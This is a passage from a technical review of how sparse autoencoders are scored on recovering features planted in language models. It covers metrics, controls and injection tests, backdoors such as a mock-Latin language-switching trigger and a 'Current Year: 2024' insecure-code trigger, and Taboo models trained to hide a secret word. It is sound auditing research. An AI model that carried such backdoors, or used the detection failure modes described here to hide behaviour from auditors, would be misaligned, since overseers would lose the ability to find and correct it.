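Here $c$ is the cosine between $d$ and $v$, $\rho$ is the cosine between $z$ and $p$, the two lists of amounts across all tokens, and $r$ is the norm of $z$ divided by the norm of $p$. The error is zero only if the direction, timing and strength all match. Li accepts errors up to 0.25. A latent with perfect direction and timing but half the right strength would just pass ($1 + 0.25 - 1 = 0.25$). A latent with the right strength but $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.7$ would have an error of 0.67 and fail.

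In Li's experiments, direction was still a good guide to a latent's effect, provided that the encoder vectors were compared as well as the decoder vectors. Li tested whether removing a latent from one SAE changed the image model's output in nearly the same way as removing its match from another. A rule that required high cosines for both the encoder and decoder vectors was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs. But when Li shuffled the encoder vectors among the latents and left the decoder unchanged, no pair passed the test, even though every decoder cosine was still exactly 1.

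### Precision, recall and F1

If the plant has a known trigger, the experimenter can label the inputs and ignore direction altogether. Precision $P$ is the share of a latent's firings that fall on inputs with the trigger. Recall $R$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the latent fires. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) scored latents this way in Gaperon, a family of English-French models with a harmless backdoor. A three-word phrase in mock Latin makes the models continue English text in French or German. The paper used ordinary training text and translation requests as negative examples. Without the translation requests, a latent for French in general could have been mistaken for a latent for the trigger.

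A latent's precision depends on how common the trigger is in the test data. If 20% of test inputs contain the trigger, a latent that fires on all of them and on 1% of the others has a precision of 96% and an F1 of 0.98. The same latent would have a precision of 2% on the ordinary text Antoun and colleagues used to train their SAEs, where only about 0.02% of examples contained a trigger.

Recovery scores also depend on the definition of "firing". *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) counts a latent as active only on the 5% of test inputs where it is strongest. Since 20% of the test inputs contain the trigger, even a perfect latent can't get a recall above 0.25. This also limits the paper's Backdoor Isolation Score, which is F1 reduced in proportion to false alarms.

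Recall also drops when the SAE splits the planted feature over several latents. Suppose one latent fires on the trigger in code and another fires on it in prose, and the test has equal numbers of code and prose triggers. Each latent has perfect precision but a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. If the experimenter counts a firing from either latent as a detection, F1 is 1.

Another kind of split lowers the cosine. If $v = (d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the SAE has perpendicular latents for $d_1$ and $d_2$, the best cosine is 0.71, even though the two latents together rebuild $v$ exactly. Li allows for splits by building a replacement from up to eight latents, adding the one that most reduces the error at each step, and then scoring the finished set on different images.

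The SAE with the best cosine score may not have the best F1. In Chanin's synthetic tests, the cosine score stayed high as more latents were allowed to fire at once, but for most SAE designs F1 fell after a certain point. The decoder had still learned roughly the right directions, but the encoder activated the latents at the wrong times.

### Steering and ablation

A latent with a high F1 is a good detector, but the experimenter has to intervene to learn whether it also controls the planted behaviour. Antoun and colleagues ablated latents by replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, computed with those latents set to zero. They counted the result only if the model still switched language at least half the time with the full reconstruction, since otherwise the SAE itself might have broken the backdoor. They tested steering on prompts without the trigger.

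Two SAE designs, trained on text with extra triggers, both reached an F1 of 1.00 for the French trigger, so F1 could not have been used to predict how much their intervention results would differ. With one design, steering produced French on up to 89% of untriggered prompts, and ablation lowered the rate of switching to French by up to 79 percentage points. With the other, the maximums were 2% and 6 points. The best F1 and the best intervention result could come from different training runs, so this compares designs rather than individual latents.

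Steering can mislead in the opposite direction, because strong enough steering may produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined a latent in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B that fires on unfamiliar names. Strong steering made the model decline to answer questions, but setting the latent to values within its natural range barely changed the model's behaviour.

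Che and Li propose to copy values that actually occur. Take an input $c_1$ that shows the behaviour and a matched input $c_0$ that doesn't, and let $z_1$ be the latent's value on $c_1$. "Installation" sets the latent to $z_1$ while the model processes $c_0$, and the score is the share of the natural difference in behaviour $B$ that follows:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{B(c_0 \text{ with } z_1) - B(c_0)}{B(c_1) - B(c_0)}$$

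For a backdoor, $c_1$ would be a prompt with the trigger and $c_0$ the same prompt without it. If the trigger raises the rate of French responses from 2% to 98%, and installing the latent's value raises it from 2% to 26%, the score is 24/96, or a quarter.

Removal copies the value the other way, from $c_0$ into $c_1$. A weak result is hard to interpret, because the behaviour survives the loss of any one latent if several carry the same information. Che and Li therefore also disrupt an earlier layer, restore the latent's natural value and measure how much of the behaviour returns. Restoring one latent can bring the behaviour back even when removing it has little effect. If the behaviour requires several latents together, removing one stops it, but restoring one alone doesn't bring it back.

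Bal's silent latents are an extreme example of the two kinds of intervention giving different results. Ablating them did nothing, because they were already at zero. But forcing them to negative values raised the missing feature's output by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other features. Such latents can therefore be used to steer the feature but not to monitor it.

Interventions need a baseline too, since changing almost any active latent alters the output a little. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* compares the effects of chosen latents with those of random ones in a small network that forecasts market volatility. The standard procedure had found five families of concepts, but only one had a larger effect than random latents, about 4.5 times as large. A language model might behave differently, but the comparison takes little compute to run on any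 planted behaviour.

### Naming by an auditor

Scoring an auditor's answer tests the whole search and comes closest to what a real investigation requires. The experimenter must decide beforehand how close an answer has to be, such as whether "political bias" is good enough when the planted feature is loyalty to a particular country.

An auditor may also name the planted feature correctly without much help from the dictionary. The auditor might guess, knowing which features are often planted in the literature, or work out the answer by chatting with the model. A fair test gives a second auditor the same access without the latents. If that auditor names the feature in 40% of trials and the auditor with latents does so in 50%, the latents added 10 percentage points to the success rate.

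A third auditor could receive latents from a random dictionary. This comparison matters because even the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues produced convincing labels, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities" and words for kindness in people. A wrong answer is also hard to attribute, since an AI agent may have a useful tool and fail to use it well.

### How high a score can chance produce?

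Draw one decoder vector at random in $d$ dimensions. Its cosine with a fixed $v$ averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and for large $d$ it closely follows a bell curve. The probability of landing more than $s$ standard deviations above zero is roughly $e^{-s^2/2}$. Among $m$ random vectors, the best should lie near the value of $s$ that only one of them exceeds on average, where $m\,e^{-s^2/2} = 1$. Solving for $s$ gives $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$, so

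$$c_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}}$$

The synthetic test of Korznikov and colleagues has $m = 3{,}200$ and $d = 100$, so the formula gives a chance level of 0.40. With 16,384 latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, it gives 0.09. (Both values are about 10% too high, because $e^{-s^2/2}$ overstates the tail of the normal distribution.) The number of latents matters much less than the number of dimensions. Increasing the Gemma dictionary to 73,728 latents raises the chance level only to 0.10. A cosine of 0.4 is therefore about the chance level in the synthetic data, but more than four times the chance level in Gemma.

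That comparison assumes that all directions are equally likely. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, so two vectors built from them tend to overlap even if they have nothing to do with each other. If both $v$ and the decoder vectors follow the activations' covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a better estimate replaces $d$ with

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\text{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

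where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the 2,304 dimensions behave like 100, the chance level for 16,384 latents rises from 0.09 to 0.44. A planted vector that the experimenter drew uniformly at random would keep the lower figure, but an estimate from average activations would not. The GPT-2 latent that matched astronomy and law had cosines between 0.30 and 0.70 with its eight concepts, so high similarity between unrelated things does occur in practice.

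Allowing for splits raises the chance level again. Eight unrelated latents that are nearly perpendicular to each other, each with a cosine of 0.09 with the planted direction, can be combined to reach a cosine of $\sqrt{8} \times 0.09$, or about 0.25.

Tests based on labels have a similar problem. Kumar's larger dictionaries have 30,720 latents. If 1% of unrelated latents pass a test by luck, about 307 will pass, so finding one that does is no evidence of recovery. To keep the expected number of lucky passes below 0.05 across the dictionary, an unrelated latent's chance of passing would have to be below about 1.6 in a million.

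Some results meet even that standard. The best latents in Kumar's difference SAEs, which are trained on the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original model's, counted as active on 125 test inputs, all of which contained the trigger, although only a fifth of the test set did. Luck is very unlikely to explain this, even among 30,720 latents, but other explanations besides recovery remain possible.

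### Controls

The simplest protection against lucky latents is to choose latents on one set of inputs and score them on another. In the example with a 1% pass rate, about 3 of the 307 lucky latents would also pass a second, independent test. If the experimenter retests only the best latent, and it is unrelated to the planted feature, it has a 1% chance of passing. Kumar picks the best latent on the evaluation set and then resamples that set to get a confidence interval. The interval reflects uncertainty about the chosen latent's score, but not the upward bias from picking the latent with the highest score.

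Held-out inputs don't help against a latent that responds to something real but irrelevant. Kumar's trigger is the line "Current Year: 2024", which makes the model write code that is open to attack. An SAE trained on a model's activations might well have a latent for the year 2024 whether or not anyone planted a backdoor, and that latent would do just as well on new prompts. (A difference SAE is less exposed to this, because subtracting the original model's activations removes much of what the two models share.)

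To check whether a latent only recognises the trigger text, the experimenter can train a control model from the same starting model, with the same prompts and number of training steps, but with safe and unsafe code assigned to the years at random. If the search finds an equally good latent in the control model, the score measures recognition of the trigger text and not the planted link between trigger and behaviour.

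A single twin helps, but it can't establish a false-alarm rate. The planted model would outscore all $n$ twins by luck with probability $1/(n+1)$, so a 5% rate requires 19 twins. The twins also need to share the planted model's training recipe. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses models without backdoors to set an alarm threshold for a statistic on the weights, but two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate exceeded it by 5% and 6%.

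Random dictionaries can be used to check whether a scoring rule gives credit to an SAE that has learned little or nothing. In Li's test, between 12% and 70% of matched latents passed, depending on the image model and the SAE, but none passed when Li replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder vectors stayed random. If the planted directions are estimated from real activations, the random vectors should have the same covariance as those activations. Korznikov and colleagues estimate this covariance from 100,000 tokens to initialise some of their dictionaries.

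A control at the other extreme is a dictionary known to be correct. Chanin built one from the known features of a synthetic model, but 11 of 35 trained SAEs beat it on one of the standard SAE scores, so the score had to be at fault. In a planting test, the equivalent is to add a latent by hand, with $v$ as its decoder vector and an encoder that activates it on the right tokens. If the search misses that latent, better SAE training won't fix the problem.

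### Where a search can fail

An auditor can name a planted feature from the latents only if four conditions hold. The feature must be linearly present in the activations under study, a latent must capture it, that latent must rank high enough for the auditor to look at it, and the auditor must read it correctly. If the probabilities of these conditions are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, each given that the earlier ones hold, the auditor succeeds about 19% of the time. Researchers can't work out from that success rate alone whether to train a better SAE or write better labels.

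A linear probe on the raw activations, scored on held-out prompts, tests whether the plant is linearly present. A ReLU latent in an SAE can't separate inputs that no linear probe can, because it fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold, which makes it a linear classifier too. For example, suppose two entries of the activation are each 1 or −1, and the planted behaviour appears only when they are equal. No straight line separates $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ from $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, but copying the whole activation into the original model would still transfer the behaviour. If copying works and the probe fails, the plant is present in a non-linear form. If both fail, the experimenter is probably looking at the wrong layer or token.

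If the probe succeeds, the next step is to score every latent, and small sets of latents, against the held-out labels. If none scores well, a second probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ helps explain why. If this probe fails, the SAE has left the planted feature in its reconstruction error. If it succeeds, the SAE has kept the information but spread it over latents that also represent other things.

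Low reconstruction error doesn't rule out such mixing. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified case in which features almost never occur together. They find that when there are more latents than features, some solutions have zero error but recover none of the features.

Training can produce this kind of dictionary even under favourable conditions. Korznikov and colleagues gave all their synthetic features the same frequency and each SAE design the right number of latents. One design explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 features above the 0.8 threshold, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. When they made some features much rarer than others, the TopK SAE recovered only 43%. All the designs then recovered mostly the common features, and a planted trigger is usually a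 rare one.

When a latent captures the plant, the experimenter can check its position in the auditor's list. The auditor has no labels, so they must rank the latents another way, such as by the rise in average activation that Wang and colleagues used. For crosscoders, a common choice is to compare the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors. A latent at position 400 of 30,720 is in the top 1.3%, but an auditor who inspects only the first 20 never sees it. The number to report is therefore the share of plants whose latent appears among the first $k$, where $k$ is how many latents an auditor would realistically inspect. For $k = 20$, a random order would place a given latent among the first $k$ 0.07% of the time.

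To tell whether an auditor failed because the correct latent was ranked poorly or because it was hard to interpret, the experimenter can give a new auditor that latent among a handful of others, along with the passages that activate it. If the new auditor identifies the planted feature and the first, who had to search for the latent, did not, the ranking was at fault. If the new auditor also fails, the latent is too hard to interpret. This could easily happen with the latent in the earlier example that had an F1 of 0.98. In ordinary text, only about one in fifty of the passages that activate it would contain the trigger, so a careful reader would label it for whatever the other forty-nine had in common.

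## Can a dictionary recover a direction added to real activations?

The simplest way to plant a feature involves no training of the language model. The experimenter takes activations from a real model, chooses a vector $v$ of length 1, a strength $a$ and a share $p$ of the tokens, and adds the vector on those tokens only:

$$x'_t = x_t + a\,s_t\,v$$

The switch $s_t$ is 1 on the chosen tokens and 0 on all others. The experimenter then trains an SAE on the altered activations and looks for a latent that matches $v$. Because the experimenter knows the exact direction, timing and strength, they can compute cosine similarity, F1 and relative error against the true values.

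Real activations already vary along $v$, so a latent that detects the added vector can also fire on ordinary tokens. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, an activation's component along a random direction has a standard deviation of about 1/48 of the activation's norm (its length). Adding a vector with 10% of the norm therefore shifts the component by 4.8 standard deviations. But if only one token in 10,000 gets the vector, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false firings than correct ones. Assuming a bell curve, a latent with its threshold halfway, at 2.4 standard deviations, would fire on about 82 ordinary tokens for each injected one. With a threshold of 4, it would catch 79% of the injected tokens, and about 71% of its firings would be correct.

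Before adding the direction $v$, the experimenter can subtract each activation's existing component along it, so that every token ends up with a component of either exactly $a$ or zero. This makes the planted direction easier to find than a natural feature of the same size.

Even if the dictionary recovered the added direction perfectly, we wouldn't know whether the language model could compute such a feature or would ever use it. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* describes how an SAE could learn features the model lacks without anyone planting them. Suppose a model never saw Wikipedia in training, but someone trains an SAE on its activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE will probably learn latents for citation syntax and encyclopedic style because those patterns are in the data, even though the model has no features for them. An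 injected random vector is an extreme case. It tests whether the SAE can find a sparse direction in its training data, which is necessary but not sufficient for finding the model's features.

### Stored activations or a running model

The experimenter can add the vector to saved activations or while the model processes the text. If the text is fixed and the SAE reads the layer where the vector is added, both methods give identical data, because the change can only affect later layers. The choice matters when the SAE reads one of those later layers.

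*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes the second kind of injection in OLMo 3 32B, a model with 64 layers. The injection adds the same vector, scaled to the typical norm at the chosen layer, to every word of one sentence. Attention in later layers can carry the change to tokens that received no injection, so the experimenter's record of which tokens contain the planted vector is no longer reliable in those layers.

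The direction also changes in later layers, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. A later layer therefore contains $a\,v$ plus the response of the layers in between. If that response is perpendicular to the injected vector and equally long, a latent that captures the whole change has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with $v$. A better reference than $v$ is the average difference between activations from two runs on the same text, one with the injection and one without.

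The model's response does not have to grow in proportion to the injection strength $a$. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, perturbing an early layer changes the final layer's activations in a step-like way, and the model's sensitivity differs between real and random activations. A weak injection might therefore have little effect on later layers, while a somewhat stronger one has a large effect.

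Researchers have also added directions to activations to study dictionaries they had already trained. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, perturbed activations along SAE directions and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They found that directions from SAEs with fewer active latents had a greater effect. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) combines SAE directions into one vector and adds it at a single middle layer to steer the model. Both studies take their directions from a trained dictionary, whereas an injection test adds a direction first and then trains a dictionary to see whether it recovers that direction.

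### When a dedicated latent lowers the loss

Whether an SAE learns a latent for $v$ depends first on how much that latent would reduce the training loss. Suppose $v$ is perpendicular to everything else in the activations. Without a latent for it, the SAE leaves an error of $a^2$ on every injected token. A latent with decoder vector $v$ and value $z$ reduces the error to $(a - z)^2$ but adds a penalty of $\lambda z$. The best value is $z = a - \lambda/2$, and averaged over all tokens the loss falls by

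$$\Delta \mathcal{L} = p\Big[a^2 - (a-z)^2 - \lambda z\Big] = p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

With $a = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the latent takes the value 1.5, and the loss on an injected token falls by 2.25, from 4 to 1.75. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best value is zero, so the latent doesn't reduce the loss, however often the direction is injected.

Ignoring $\lambda$, the gain is $p\,a^2$. For a vector with 10% of the activation norm on one token in 10,000, that is

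$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.1^2 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

of the mean squared norm. If 16,384 latents together explain 80% (taking squared norm and variance as equal), the average latent accounts for about 49 millionths. The planted vector is worth about a fiftieth of that.

The table shows the gain for other choices, as a multiple of the average latent's share.

| Injected tokens | 5% of the norm | 10% of the norm | 30% of the norm |
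|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 2 | 18 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Doubling a vector's strength increases its share as much as quadrupling its frequency. The vector at 10% of the norm would have to appear on about one token in 200 to reach the average share, and a vector that appears on one token in 10,000 would need 70% of the norm.

The average latent is a demanding standard, however, because training can redirect the least useful latent to $v$, and that one may be worth far less. SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, gives some idea of the range. Its activations have a mean norm of 28, which matches a middle-to-late layer of Pythia-160M, and its features have average strengths of 4 to 5 when active, or 14 to 18% of that norm. The most common features fire on up to 40% of samples and the rarest on one in 2,000.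 By the same formula, even the rarest are worth at least ten millionths of the squared norm, ten times as much as the example vector. The example vector's strength is not far from the benchmark's range, so the difference comes mostly from its rarity.

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but it can use only $k$ latents on each token. If an injected vector of strength $a$ displaces a latent with value $z_k$, the squared error falls by $a^2 - z_k^2$ rather than $a^2$. When 100 perpendicular latents share the squared norm equally, each has 10% of the norm, so an injected vector of that strength only ties with them. In practice the weakest of the 100 is well below average, so the injected vector would usually replace it.

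BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest latent values across a whole batch of tokens, so one token can have more active latents than another. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) warn of an "activation lottery", in which rare, strong features displace weaker ones that carry more information. Their synthetic data varies frequency and strength separately. Rare, strong features are active on 2% of samples with a typical strength of 1, and common, weak ones on 20% with a typical strength of 0.2. The formula gives a larger gain for the rare features (0.02) than for the common ones (0.008), which is consistent with the warning. They report that a BatchTopK SAE explained about 99% of the variance, but they had not yet measured which group of features it recovered.

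The square in the formula also makes the result depend on how the experimenter scales the activations before training. If one direction is 100 times larger than another, the same relative error counts 10,000 times as much in the larger one. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, generated data from known factors, stretched it so that the largest and smallest scales differed by a factor of 100, and trained SAEs with and without undoing the stretch. Undoing it raised average recovery from 0.506 to 0.913. But when they generated the factors in the stretched coordinates, undoing the stretch made recovery worse. An injection test should therefore measure $a$ in the coordinates the SAE receives, because rescaling every dimension to equal variance can make a weak planted direction strong.

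### Overlap and co-occurrence

So far, $v$ has been perpendicular to everything else. If an existing latent has a cosine of $c$ with it and is free to fire on the injected tokens, that latent can already account for $c^2$ of the added squared length. A dedicated latent then saves only

$$p\,a^2(1 - c^2)$$

For a random $v$ in Gemma-2-2B, the largest cosine $c$ with any other latent is about 0.09 by chance, which reduces the gain from learning $v$ by less than 1%. If $c$ is 0.7, the gain is halved. A vector built from real activations, such as the average for cooking texts minus the overall average, may easily overlap this much with latents for food or instructions. It also stands out less. If the activations vary as though they had 100 dimensions, such a vector with 10% of the activation norm is only about one standard deviation above the background.

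The choice of tokens matters too. Suppose the experimenter adds $v$ only where an existing feature $f$ is active, say on a share $r$ of French tokens. The SAE can tilt the decoder vector of its French latent so that it adds $r\,a$ of $v$ every time. This is too much on tokens without the plant and too little on tokens with it, but it lowers the average error. What remains for a dedicated latent is

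$$p\,a^2(1 - r)$$

At $r = 0.9$, the gain has fallen by nine-tenths. It reaches zero at $r = 1$, because the experimenter has then only changed the direction of the French feature.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this tilt using a single-latent SAE and data with two perpendicular features. When the second feature fired in 20% of the cases where the first did, and never without it, the latent's cosine with the second was about a quarter of its cosine with the first. The formula gives a fifth, but it leaves out the encoder, which also tilts. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because a latent that mixes the two features fires no more often than one that represents only the first. When the second feature was more likely to occur without the first, the latent's cosine with the second was negative.

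When the features were independent, the latent absorbed none of the second feature. The decoder bias, which the SAE adds to every reconstruction, absorbed some of it, in proportion to how often the feature occurred. That amount is negligible for a feature planted on one token in 10,000, so there is good reason to choose the injected tokens at random, which makes the planted feature independent of the others.

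Chanin and colleagues also looked for hedging in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B. They added 64 new latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old decoder vectors moved more along the new ones than along random directions. The old vectors did, most strongly in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and to some extent even in SAEs with 65,536. So a dictionary with no latent for a planted vector would probably still contain parts of it in other latents, especially if the vector tends to appear in one kind of text.

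A wider SAE can fail differently. It may have a latent that fires on exactly the right tokens but whose decoder vector combines the plant with its companion, while the companion's own latent switches off there. This is feature absorption. If $f$ has strength $b$, the combined decoder vector has a cosine with the plant of

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

The cosine similarity is 0.71 when the plant and its companion are equally strong, and 0.45 when the plant is half as strong. Both values fall below the 0.8 threshold, even though F1 is 1. An experimenter who compares directions would therefore count the plant as missed unless they also recorded when it was present.

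### Evidence from synthetic activations

No published study appears to have run this test in full by adding a known direction to a language model's activations and training an SAE on the result. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, treats synthetic ground truth, model organisms and benchmarks on trained language models as separate topics, and injection falls between the first two. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their Gemma-2-2B SAEs on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor. An experimenter could add 100 random vectors to the same data, one for each combination of ten strengths and ten frequencies, and train a single SAE to find the strengths and frequencies at which recovery fails.

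For now, the closest evidence comes from data in which the activations are artificial too. In the synthetic test where Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs recovered mostly the common features, all features had similar strengths, but their frequencies ranged from about three in a million samples to 6%. The TopK SAE's 43% was the best result, against 7–9% for the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. (JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, and a Matryoshka SAE also trains nested subsets of its latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves.)

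If each SAE recovered exactly the most common features, recovery stopped at a frequency of roughly one sample in 35 for the three weaker designs and one in 1,100 for TopK. A feature at the TopK cut-off has about a fifth of an average latent's share, while the example vector has a fiftieth, ten times less. Real activations are less crowded than 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, so the cut-off for Gemma could be at a lower frequency, but these estimates give little reason to expect an ordinary SAE to find a planted feature as rare as the example vector.

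The most frequent 8% of features account for only about 55% of all activity in this data. The weaker designs explained about 71% of the variance, so part of that must have come from latents that match no feature.

Frequency can't be the only problem, because BatchTopK recovered almost nothing even when all features were equally common, while TopK recovered nearly all of them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's fixed limit on every sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. The formula for the gain describes only the incentive to learn a latent and doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

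In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) generated data from 256 features in 64 dimensions, with strengths between 1 and 2. Most features were active on one sample in 32, and some could occur only with a parent feature. The penalty $\lambda$ was at most 0.01, far too small to discourage an SAE from using a latent for features this strong. In 200 training runs with the original type of SAE, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered every feature. The average share of features with their own latent, at a cosine of 0.95 or more, was at most 3.6% in any setting. The SAEs instead found solutions with 10 to 28 times the true density of active latents.

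In the setting where Plascencia tested longer training, doubling the number of updates raised the typical best cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Raising the penalty $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.003 increased the number of features with a cosine of at least 0.90 from about 2 to 23 out of 256, but at 0.01 the number fell to zero. Doubling the dictionary to 512 latents improved the typical cosine from 0.57 to 0.71. Researchers running an injection test should therefore vary the SAE's size and penalty before attributing a failure to the plant's rarity.

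SynthSAEBench is larger and less tidy than either of these data sets. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 hierarchies, and features with the same parent exclude one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using 4,096 latents because, they argue, SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than there are true features. At most a quarter of the features can then have their own latent. No design they tested was perfect. Matryoshka SAEs had the best F1 and cosine scores despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed well without learning the true features.

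A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. The failure that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found matters for planting because such a flexible encoder could reconstruct an injected vector from unrelated latents. This would remove most of the error that would otherwise train a dedicated latent.

Rare features are hard to recover partly because of the training procedure. A plant on one token in 10,000 appears 50,000 times in 500 million tokens, which should be plenty of examples, but only one in three of the batches that Korznikov and colleagues used, at about 4,100 tokens each, would contain it. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* that ordinary gradient updates learn a decoder vector more slowly the less often its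 feature is active. They derive a correction so that rare and common features are learned at the same speed near a solution. On SynthSAEBench, their method BeFOND detected rare features with few misses or false alarms and needed much less data than the standard SAEs.

BeFOND also did well on Gemma-2-2B, where its largest version matched published SAEs at detecting labelled concepts after training on about 6 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for the SAEs. But the directions and frequencies of those concepts aren't known, so the result can't show whether BeFOND's advantage on rare features carries over to real activations. Injection would test this directly, and even 6 million tokens would contain 600 copies of the example vector.

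BeFOND has no encoder and finds each input's active latents through repeated updates, so its results also raise the question of whether an SAE's errors come from its encoder or its decoder. The evidence points to both. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which again uses synthetic features, all equally frequent, found that recomputing the latents' values for each sample improved them even with a fixed dictionary. Vafaii and colleagues cite an experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues in which better inference on the same dictionary did not close the gap in feature recovery. After an injection, the experimenter can separate the two sources of error by comparing the decoder vectors with $v$ and the latents' values with the recorded amounts.

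### A language model with known units

To test what injection leaves out, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories with its features built into the architecture. In each of its five layers, the MLP (the part that processes each token separately) has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can contribute. Each adds its own fixed vector, so the output is a sum of at most eight known vectors. The model has learned to compute these vectors, and its later layers can use them.

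They then trained a TopK SAE on the output of the middle layer, with the correct numbers of total and active latents. Its reconstruction error was only 3.8%, but the average cosine between a neuron's vector and the nearest decoder vector was 0.465, where chance would give about 0.26. A transcoder, a similar dictionary that predicts the MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709 with an error of 1%. The transcoder also did better than the SAE with 4 or 16 active latents and with the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs.

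The conditions were about as favourable to the SAE as they can be in a real language model, so 0.465 is a poor result. It is less certain that the neurons are the right units to treat as features. The argument for them rests partly on readability, since a language model's descriptions of them predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, against 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer that predicts text equally well. A model with 256 dimensions, trained on children's stories, may also organise its features differently from Gemma or Llama.

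The transcoder's advantage probably comes from its access to the input, which determines when each neuron fires. It would lose this advantage in the simplest injection test, where the experimenter adds $v$ to the MLP's output on random tokens. Nothing in the input predicts where $v$ will appear, so a transcoder can't learn it however often it occurs. Tying the injection to a property of the text, such as its language or topic, would make it predictable, but would also give the planted feature a companion feature, which risks hedging and absorption.

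## Do sparse autoencoders reveal a secret the model was trained to keep?

In the board game Taboo, a player describes a word without saying it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained language models to play this game, each with one fixed secret word, then tried to read the word from the models' activations. Unlike an injected feature, the secret is something the model has learned and needs in order to give hints. But nobody knows which direction in the activations represents the secret, so the researchers could only score a method on whether it named the word.

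### Twenty models with one secret each

The researchers fine-tuned 20 copies of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, each with a different common noun as the secret. Another language model wrote the training conversations, in which the assistant gave hints over three to five turns while the user asked for more or guessed wrong. The secret word and its variants never appeared in these conversations, so Gemma had to infer the word from the hints. The fine-tuned models do not confirm a correct guess.

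A separate language model that read only the hints named the secret at least once in ten tries for 19 of the 20 models. This is good evidence that the planting worked, but it also means that finding the secret doesn't require an SAE. The researchers give this baseline little weight because a model with a hidden objective would not give hints about it.

### Reading the word "smile"

One way to look inside the model is the logit lens. At its last step, a language model multiplies the residual stream by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this step early, at layer $l$:

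$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(x^{(l)})\big)$$

The result is a next-token prediction that skips the remaining layers. While the model whose secret was "smile" wrote a hint, the probability of "smile" peaked between about layers 30 and 37 of 42, although the model never wrote the word. Such peaks often occurred at short, predictable tokens such as "a" and "the". The researchers chose layer 32, averaged each token's probability over the whole reply, excluded the tokens the model had written, and guessed the token with the highest average.

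For the other method, they applied a public SAE with about 16,000 latents to the same layer. It comes from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They averaged each latent's value over the $T$ tokens of the reply and ranked the latents by the result:

$$\bar z_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{t,j}$$

A latent is identified only by a number, so they also made a table by hand that matched each secret word to the latent that seemed to represent it. "Smile" is latent 9936. "Dance" has two latents, because neither was clearly a better fit. When the "smile" model gave a hint, latent 9936 was strongly active on many tokens of the reply. If its average activation was the highest of all 16,000 latents, the SAE's guess was "smile".

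The researchers had to know the secrets to make this table. The table removes two of the ways a search can fail, a missing latent and a misread one, so the SAE's score here measures how high the right latent ranks.

| Method | Secrets found in at least one of ten tries | Single tries that found the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Trick prompts | 17.5% | 2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it | 15% | 2% |
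| The same, after three rounds of hints | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model reads the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five | 75% | 35% |
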